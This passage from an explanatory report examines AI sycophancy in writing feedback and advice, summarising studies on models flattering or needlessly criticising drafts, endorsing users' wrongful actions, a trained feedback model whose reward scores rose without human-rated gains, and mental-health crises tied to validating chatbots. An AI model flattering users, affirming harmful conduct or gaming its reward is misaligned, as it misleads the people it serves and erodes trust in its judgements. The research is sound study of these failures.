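| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The ordinary model gave a poem more favourable feedback when the user said they had written it, and more favourable still when the user said they liked it. Each comparison used the same piece of work, so its quality cannot explain the difference. A version that Naveed and Fain had instructed to flatter people responded no more strongly to "I really like" than the ordinary model did.

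The last row shows that when users said they disliked a piece, the feedback became more negative in nearly every comparison. The model shifted its feedback towards the user's opinion, whether good or bad, so it wasn't simply flattering writers. A modest writer who apologises for a good draft may get a harsher reading than a confident writer with a bad one. The percentages show only how often the feedback changed, not how much, and the feedback given when users hadn't commented on the piece may not have been accurate either. Still, a writer who wants a steadier opinion has good reason not to say whose work it is or what they think of it.

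### Can models find the main fault?

An assistant might praise a weak story because it hasn't detected what is wrong. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Help Me Write a Story* by making three damaged copies of each of 326 very short stories. They swapped two neighbouring sentences in one copy, deleted a sentence from another, and translated the third into German and back ten times. In one original, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph. The copy with swapped sentences calls the photograph their favourite of the trip before the stranger has agreed to take it.

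Eight models gave feedback on all 1,304 stories. Every prompt told the model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if it found no problems. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave this reply at random would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave that reply in 43% of its responses and was right 29% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 gave it in 25% and was right 40% of the time, so most of the stories it called perfect were damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it in only 7% and was right about half the time.

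People then rated 1,920 pieces of the feedback. GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.83 out of 1 on whether its suggestions would improve the story, 0.76 on whether they dealt with the biggest problem, and 0.59 on whether they would repair the damage. Across all the models, suggestions were much less likely to repair a missing or misplaced sentence than the awkward wording left by repeated translation. The models were also better at noticing faults in the prose than faults in how the story fitted together, so they may be less helpful with a dull short story whose sentences are clean but whose middle drags.

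Some models were instead too critical. Gemini and Google's smaller Gemma models rarely called any story perfect, and kept suggesting changes to stories that nobody had damaged. Raters thought less of those suggestions than of the ones for damaged stories. Human readers were more willing than the models to say that a story had no problems. The models' weakness was therefore poor judgement about when to praise and when to criticise, which could lead to either flattery or needless criticism.

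The form of the request mattered too. When the researchers asked for the one problem in a single sentence, the feedback scored 0.44 for addressing the biggest problem. When they asked for a bulleted list and named the kinds of fault to look for, it scored 0.72. A list has more chances to include the right point, so the higher score doesn't prove that the models read the stories more carefully. Still, it suggests that a company that shortens replies to save on computing could make criticism less useful, even if it never tells the model to be kinder.

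These models are now very old, and a current one would probably find a misplaced sentence in a five-sentence story easily. The raters also disagreed a good deal about which stories were perfect. The study's method is more useful than its results, because stories have no right answers, and damaging one on purpose gives researchers a known fault to look for.

### Training a model to criticise usefully

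*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, September 2026) used the ratings from that study to train models that give better feedback. It is a rare example of researchers choosing a reward signal for writing advice and publishing the results.

They first trained three small scoring models on the 1,920 rated pieces of feedback. One predicts priority, or whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem. Another predicts specificity, or whether the feedback fits this story in particular. The third predicts actionability, or whether following the advice would improve the story. The reward signal is the average of the three scores.

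The model in training then writes eight different pieces of feedback on the same story, and the training procedure compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the eight rewards average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10 (invented figures). Feedback that scores 0.85 has an advantage of 1.5, so training makes similar feedback more likely, while feedback that scores 0.60 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. Training this way doesn't require anyone to write ideal feedback for the model to copy, or to revise the stories to test the advice.

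The researchers trained small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba in this way. Five people with writing or editing experience then used a five-point scale to rate 600 pieces of feedback from three versions of Google's Gemma and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Priority | Actionability | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before this training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
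| Gemma trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Both trained versions gave significantly more constructive feedback than the original, and a small model gave better feedback than a larger commercial one. How constructive raters found the feedback overall was most closely linked to how actionable it was. For example, telling a writer to cut the second visit to the lawyer and move the argument forward is more helpful than telling them that the middle drags.

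The priority results are less encouraging. According to the researchers' scoring model, training on all three scores raised Gemma's priority from 0.67 to 0.93 on the set that included the damaged stories, with smaller but clear gains on two other collections. Human raters saw almost no change, from 4.23 to 4.24. Gemma's scores from the model rose without Gemma getting better at finding the main problem, as far as these readers could tell. The scoring model was only a rough guide to begin with, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings.

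Stahl and colleagues also left encouragement out of the reward, because they could judge whether praise was appropriate only for stories whose damage they knew about. Their method therefore teaches a model to criticise but doesn't teach it when to praise a passage. They did not measure whether the writers enjoyed the feedback or would have come back for more, which a company selling subscriptions would want to know.

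### The case for praise

A writer who hears only about faults may give up, or may cut the best passage while fixing others. Writing tutors know this. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors at American universities and built the tutors' methods into a prototype called Writor. It comments on a draft without rewriting it, starting with up to five criticisms and three pieces of praise, each linked to a passage.

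Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried it and rated its balance of praise and criticism highest, at 3.84 on a five-point scale. One interviewee liked that it explained what was good about a passage, so students could do it again. Another was annoyed that ChatGPT always found something to change, even when nothing needed changing. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about flattery, and it fits what Rashkin and colleagues saw in the Gemini and Gemma models.

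The experts rated Writor's overall helpfulness at only 3.00, so a good balance was not enough to make the feedback very useful. The study also did not compare Writor with a version that gave no praise. Twenty-two of the thirty experts tried Writor on someone else's sample essay or cover letter. They were judging how the praise would affect a student, which they know a lot about, but they could not be flattered by it themselves because the writing was not theirs.

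Some users like being praised. Caddy (2026), in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, found AI's constant praise annoying and then met people who love it. The person quoted in the headline recognises the flattery and enjoys it anyway. Someone who writes poems for fun and never plans to publish them may lose little from such praise, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they are using the product wrongly.

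There is also some evidence that a warmer assistant does no harm to simple writing. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person revised the emails after getting feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a scale from 0 to 5, the emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the version told to prioritise accuracy, 0.29 with the ordinary one and 0.24 with the most sycophantic one. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality. But another language model graded them, and the emails were short and fairly easy, with few subtle faults that a flattering assistant might fail to point out.

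### What separates useful praise from flattery

Flattery is much more objectionable when a writer has to decide something, such as whether to submit a novel, hand in an essay or send a job application. Praise is useless as evidence for that decision if the assistant gives it to everyone. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all the feedback on student work that it examined, from every model. It cites a warning that indiscriminate praise can seem insincere, and research suggesting that praise can reduce motivation when it focuses on a person's traits rather than their effort or way of working.

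Liu and colleagues tried to avoid flattery by making Writor's praise specific. In their own audit of its output, 33 of 36 pieces of praise referred to details in the sentence they were about. This is better than "great job" or praise for an extraordinary voice, because the writer can check the remark against the sentence and see what to do again. For example, telling the writer of the paragraph about the whistling father that the repetition makes readers doubt his happiness gives them a reason to keep the repetition.

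But specific praise can still be false. An assistant could call the predictable ending of the dull short story "a quietly devastating final image". Writor's praise was measurably more enthusiastic, as well as more specific, than the praise from a plain prompt. In the audit, Writor produced 60 criticisms and 36 pieces of praise, exactly the five-to-three ratio that its designers had set as the limit. If it keeps to that ratio for good and bad drafts alike, writers can't tell from the amount of praise whether their draft is good.

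Useful praise therefore has to depend on the work. If the assistant would have said the same about a worse draft, the remark is flattery, however detailed or kindly meant. For a rough check, a writer can borrow Rashkin and colleagues' method by damaging a copy of the story, pasting it into a new conversation and seeing whether the praise changes. The assistant should also mention the main fault, because three accurate compliments can still mislead a writer who is never told that the middle of the story drags.

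### How much of this comes from business models?

There is evidence for parts of the usual explanation, which is that companies train assistants on users' taste for flattery to keep them paying. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people's choices between answers, which RLHF uses for training, can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. This was important because it identified a cause of sycophancy in ordinary training data. But the finding is now three years old, and such data could have the same effect at a developer that sells nothing.

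Naveed and Fain provide newer evidence about what users reward, although in their separate experiment 200 people discussed policy questions. On a standard test, the version of the assistant told to prioritise accuracy kept to correct answers under pressure much better than the ordinary version, ending with 81.9% right against 59.6%. Yet participants rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. A company choosing on satisfaction alone would drop the more accurate version, much as OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update.

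This incentive may have a limit. In the same experiment, participants did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. If that holds for writing, a company would gain little by making a fairly warm assistant more flattering. The instruction to prioritise accuracy may also have made the assistant colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Participants may have disliked the assistant's manner rather than its honesty, in which case a company could make it warmer without making it less honest.

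In the SyPr results, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash overpraised about twice as often as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so their makers earn no monthly fee from many of the people who use them. If charging a subscription were the main cause of excess praise, one would expect the opposite result. Subscriptions could still have an effect, because the models differ in other ways. Qwen3 30B is fairly small, the four companies use different training data, and the makers of open-weight models also want people to like them.

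Memory features may also connect commercial aims to flattery. An assistant that remembers a writer's characters and earlier drafts is more useful and harder to leave for a rival. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, describes an MIT and Penn State University study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared how five models behaved with and without this conversation history. The history made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and agreeableness increased most when a model had a condensed profile of the user.

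For some models, even random text from made-up conversations, with nothing in it about the user, increased agreement. So the length of a conversation can matter, as well as what the model knows about the person. A novelist who discusses one book with an assistant for months gives it both a long history and plenty of personal detail. However, the study measured agreement and the mirroring of political views, and agreement can rise without more praise. It also did not examine why companies add memory or whether they charge for it.

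None of these studies varied what users paid or how a company earned its money, so they can't show how much excess praise pricing causes. Comparing companies doesn't show this either, because companies with different prices also have different models. Randomly giving people free or paid plans would show the effect of any differences in system prompts and features between the plans. But if both plans used the same model, the experiment would miss any effect the company's need for renewals had already had on that model's training. Comparing ChatGPT before and after it introduced adverts would also be unreliable, since OpenAI replaced the underlying models during that period.

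## What does an agreeable, habit-forming assistant do to its users?

Most of the evidence comes from people who asked a chatbot for personal advice or company, and little from people who asked about their writing. But many people use the same product for both, so the same training shapes its feedback on a cover letter and its advice about a quarrel with a sister. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

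### One agreeable conversation

The best-known study of how an assistant's agreement affects users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It first tested whether 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorse people's actions more readily than other people do.

| What the prompts contained | Number of prompts | Human answers that endorsed the action | AI answers that endorsed it |
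|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's headline is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the first row of the chart, where the models are 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The average gap is 48 points, so the models endorsed the user in about 87% of cases, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 is the models' own rate rather than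 a gap.

The 87% covers only answers that clearly took a side, which for the typical model meant 885 of the 3,027. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that the pattern held when they counted the unclear answers in other ways. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's. The models also differed widely. On the Reddit posts, Gemini sided with the author in 18% of cases and Qwen in 79%, according to The Decoder. Newer models have since replaced all 11.

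The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got agreement with those who got criticism.

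| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already knew the other person and had their own view of what happened. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. This may be partly because agreeable replies seldom mentioned how the other person might see things.

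Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies. They rated the quality of these replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted their source 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

Naveed and Fain left open whether people dislike an accurate assistant's honesty or only its manner. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues bears on this question because it varied agreement and tone separately. Agreement raised quality ratings, while a warmer tone made no significant difference. People seem to reward the agreement itself, at least when the subject is a quarrel.

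The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral assistant. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", which goes well beyond ordinary frankness. This harsh criticism may have made people more apologetic, so the gap may overstate the effect of agreement.

Newer work gives some support to that reading. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict. Among 1,099 people, the agreeable chatbot did not increase blame of the other person or make participants less willing to take that person's perspective. The earlier 2026 paper measured willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but the damage from one agreeable chat may be smaller than that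 paper suggests.

Cheng and colleagues also write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured only whether people said they would come back. The best evidence on actual return visits is still what OpenAI's employees said about the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Why users' ratings miss the harm

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they cancelled on a friend at the last minute, and it replies that they were right to put themselves first. The user feels better and clicks thumbs-up. The friend, who would have liked an apology, can't rate the reply. If the friendship weakens over the next few months, the user may never connect that with the advice, because they can't see what would have happened after a different answer.

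A satisfaction score therefore counts this conversation as a success. If the difference in apology rates from the experiments held in ordinary life, about one friend in four would not get an apology that frank criticism would have prompted, and the company's records would show only higher ratings. Collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal this, because they all come from the person who enjoyed the answer.

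Asking users whether the assistant was fair would not work either. In the live-chat experiment reported in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of people who talked to the agreeable model described it in their own words as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one.

Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude that could weaken users' control over their own judgements or decisions, and found that users tended to rate them favourably. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

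Flattery about writing escapes measurement in the same way, because any rejection comes long after the click.

### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out two early studies of emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses in November 2024, 1,743 from some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 from a random sample of voice mode users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend.

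The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical. The researchers also used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, such as pet names or requests for support. Most of the heavy users they followed had almost none in their conversations, but a few had it in more than half. A company that looks only at its average user would miss these people.

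*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a 28-day trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

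On average, people spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, but the heaviest user spent nearly 28. Those who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally, and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and starting scores.

This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to spend beyond their five minutes. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, participants who broke up with a partner in the second week would probably be lonelier at the end of the month, and they might also spend their evenings talking to ChatGPT. Heavy users would then be lonelier on average. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for those who became lonely during the month because of something like a break-up.

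The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. About 61% of recruits did not finish, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The link between heavy use and loneliness may still be partly causal, and it could run both ways. Lonely people may use the chatbot more and see friends less as a result.

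Following people for longer doesn't remove the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) concludes from repeated surveys that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. Yet among people who kept using chatbots, intensity of use at the first survey did not predict wellbeing at the second. The estimated effect was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.09.

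### Newer trials

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by controlling how often people talked to an AI. One group of 2,028 people had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The researchers also controlled how friendly the model was using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait. Its behaviour ranged from cold and formal to joking, talking about its feelings and expressing interest in the relationship.

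In the first session, participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. They never found the friendlier versions more helpful, but they were about six points sadder when conversations with those versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of daily use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

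Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. If they are right, it complicates Nick Turley's argument that a company focused on long-term retention has no reason to flatter. His argument depends on the pleasure wearing off, which may happen within weeks, but users may still keep coming back out of habit.

These results warrant caution. Sadness grew mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and the trial varied friendliness, not flattery. The most appealing version was also only moderately friendly, so a company that kept making its assistant warmer would eventually make it less appealing.

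In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving unwise behaviour such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, but they spent no less time with others and their mood was no worse. The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot making people feel almost as well understood as their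 friends did, which made the friends seem less special.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The agreeable style was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a personality, as ChatGPT now does, may therefore not protect them from flattery. Still, 45% chose another style, so an assistant that flatters everyone by default would give many people a style they don't want.

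Not every trial finds an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial this small could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction.

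### The severe cases

Trial averages are little help in studying rare disasters, which researchers could not ethically provoke. In the best-known collection of cases, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* uncovered nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

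Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. If so, any design that prolongs conversations also leaves users less protected.

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and published its findings. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

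Reporters find cases through families, lawsuits and people who come forward, so we can't use 50 cases to estimate how common such crises are, and the true number could be far higher. We also can't tell from individual cases whether ChatGPT caused a crisis, worsened one that had already begun, or was simply what the person was using at the time.

OpenAI's figures cover the whole user base, but they count signs in what people typed, not diagnoses. Some people with psychosis would use ChatGPT whatever its effect on them, so the percentages don't measure harm. The figures also date from after OpenAI made a less validating model the default, so they may understate how common these signs were in the spring, when the company wasn't yet searching conversations for distress. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be underestimating the risk, because studies suggest that 5%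 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, though that range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, not how many came to harm.

The April 2025 update, which OpenAI released after testers came back to it more often, came too late to explain these crises well. Sam Altman was already receiving strange emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, so whatever drew those users in was present before the update.

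### When a company changes or charges for an attachment

When users become attached to an assistant, the company that runs it gains unusual power over them, because it can change the assistant or charge for it at any time. An early example is Replika, an app for creating an AI friend. It used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". This is one person's memory of forum posts, so we can't tell from it how many people suffered or how many paid.

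Still, the case shows how a company can make money from users' attachment. A user grows fond of a particular companion and can't switch to a rival app without losing its memory of them and its way of talking. The company then starts charging for part of the relationship.

A company can also profit without charging for anything new, if attached users are slower to cancel. In the earlier invented example, a subscriber who brought in $17 a month was worth $170 when 10% of subscribers cancelled each month. If attachment halved cancellations to 5%, the same subscriber would be worth $340.

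GPT-4o is the larger and better-documented case. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except perhaps the original, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, a joke many users disliked. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who wrote in Japanese that the old model had been like a friend, adding, "I cried all morning". Others complained only that the new model reasoned badly.

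Users protesting under the hashtag #keep4o called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The company permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to other models and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

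Emotional attachment was only part of the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of it in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Other people had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, and found its replacement less creative and less nuanced. One called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Paying customers in particular objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. A novelist who had worked out how to get good line edits from GPT-4o could have been just as angry as someone who loved it, without being unhealthily attached to it. These posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users in general.

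When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, people on the free plan who missed it had to subscribe to use it again. This let OpenAI earn money from their attachment, whether or not it intended to. A deliberate plan seems less likely because OpenAI had removed the model before it knew how strongly people would object, and retired it six months later despite the protests. OpenAI may also have restricted access to save money.

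Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests several questions policymakers could ask AI companies, including whether they have run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour to measure the effect on retention and upgrades to paid accounts. OpenAI's answer would help show whether it knew the commercial value of its users' attachment.

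### What is known about writers

None of these trials gave people feedback on their own drafts. The closest evidence comes from emails that participants wrote in Naveed and Fain's study. People who got feedback from the assistant that put accuracy first added an average of 14.7 words when they revised, compared with 6.7 for those with a mildly sycophantic assistant. The averages for the ordinary assistant and the most sycophantic one were both about nine words.

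This may mean that gentler feedback left people more content with their first drafts, but the researchers did not ask how good they thought those drafts were. Longer emails aren't necessarily better. Flattery didn't keep people talking longer, as all four versions led to about three exchanges per email.

The same researchers did measure confidence when other participants discussed policy questions. People became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and in 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. If the result holds and carries over to writing, a frank assistant would more often leave people with doubts about a draft, which would be useful when the draft is weak but discouraging when it is good.

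Writers can also become overconfident without any flattery. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) had researchers edit abstracts for scientific papers. They were more confident in their edits when the original text came from an AI, mainly because it seemed more readable, but reviewers were no more likely to accept those abstracts. A company can therefore make writers more confident by making the assistant's text more readable, without making the assistant more flattering.

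Praise may also give some writers confidence they need, as one expert who tried the tool built by Liu and colleagues believed. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes MIT researchers who doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. They distinguish shifting an answer towards the user's beliefs from softening its delivery. A nervous beginner might accept accurate criticism more readily if it came with reassurance. The researchers are testing who benefits from which kind of sycophancy but have no results yet.

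Fang and colleagues report the most relevant finding on reliance. Among people who spent longer with ChatGPT, those assigned impersonal topics showed more emotional dependence than those who chose their own. So people can become dependent on a chatbot without discussing their feelings with it. But the impersonal topics were subjects such as saving money or the history of technology, not the participants' own writing. Participants also chose how long to spend with ChatGPT so, as before, we can't tell whether the extra time caused the dependence.

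It is not yet known whether writers come to need an assistant's approval, but research on personal advice suggests how they might. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small. Similarly, a novelist whose assistant has just praised a chapter might feel that it has been read enough and not take it to a writing group, where people would be slower to understand it and might not like it.

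## Does the writing get better or worse?

An assistant usually makes a piece of writing more appealing to ordinary readers, but it also tends to make different writers' work more alike. Whether people then write better or worse without it depends on how they used it. A company that charges individual writers can learn from ratings and renewals whether its customers like their own texts. But customers won't complain that strangers' stories have started to resemble theirs, because they can't see it happening.

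### Better-liked stories that resemble one another

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

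Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they seemed. Writers who had done badly on a short creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The researchers also used software to compare the stories' meanings. Access to AI ideas made a story more similar to the others in its group, by about a tenth of the full range of similarity among unaided stories. Offering five ideas instead of one raised the ratings further but did little to reduce the similarity. Each writer therefore had good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied.

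*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that found the same pattern. Each story passed along a chain of six contributors, who planned it, wrote it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. In some chains all six were people, and in others all six were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative, giving them an average of 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 4.35 for the all-human ones. But AI stories written from the same prompt differed less from each other, scoring 0.19 on a measure of difference, against 0.53 for the human stories. Two separate AI chains came up with the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

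The comparison is a little unfair to human writers, because six strangers, each paid $3.25 for about 20 minutes' work, are unlikely to match one committed author. Some of the variety in the human writing came from people straying from the prompt.

Other work supports the finding about variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4's did. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), individual quality rose and effort fell, but diversity declined as more people adopted the same AI agent. If that holds outside the laboratory, the most popular assistants reduce variety the most, regardless of price.

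The loss of diversity seems to depend on who supplies the idea. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), people wrote metaphors alone, with AI-generated ideas, or with AI refining their own ideas. The AI's ideas reduced collective diversity, while its refinements preserved it. Li and colleagues also put one person into an otherwise all-AI story-writing chain. When that person planned the story, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied as a collection. When the person made the revisions instead, variety rose but creativity fell.

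This is fairly reassuring about everyday use, because most writing requests to ChatGPT concern text the user has supplied. But a metaphor is much shorter than a chapter, and an assistant that rewrites a whole chapter may also replace some of its ideas.

### Which readers think it is better?

Ordinary readers rated the stories in both experiments, and experts can judge quite differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The same writers and 131 members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better one without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group preferred the human passage.

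| Judges | AI given instructions and examples | AI trained further on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Members of the public | 44.0% | 31.1% |

When the AI had only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the public had no clear preference. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI's writing. All the models are old, so the first column may understate what current ones can do. The change between the columns matters more because it suggests that experts objected to habits that different training could remove.

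Members of the public tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts paid more attention to narrative voice, concrete images and the portrayal of a character's mind, and they objected when a passage explained too much. One writer learned that a passage they had preferred came from an AI, and worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability".

### What quick preferences teach a model

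In RLHF, a standard formula for turning people's choices between two answers into scores is:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two revisions are equally good but 60% of people pick the longer one, the formula gives the longer revision an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then rewards the model for the longer version every time, although 40% of people preferred the shorter one.

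Training can favour familiar phrasing in a similar way. If half of readers love an unusual image and half dislike it, their choices cancel out and the image gains no advantage. If 55% choose a familiar phrase over a plain one, the familiar phrase gains an advantage of 0.20. Training a model on these choices therefore rewards the familiar phrase but not the unusual image.

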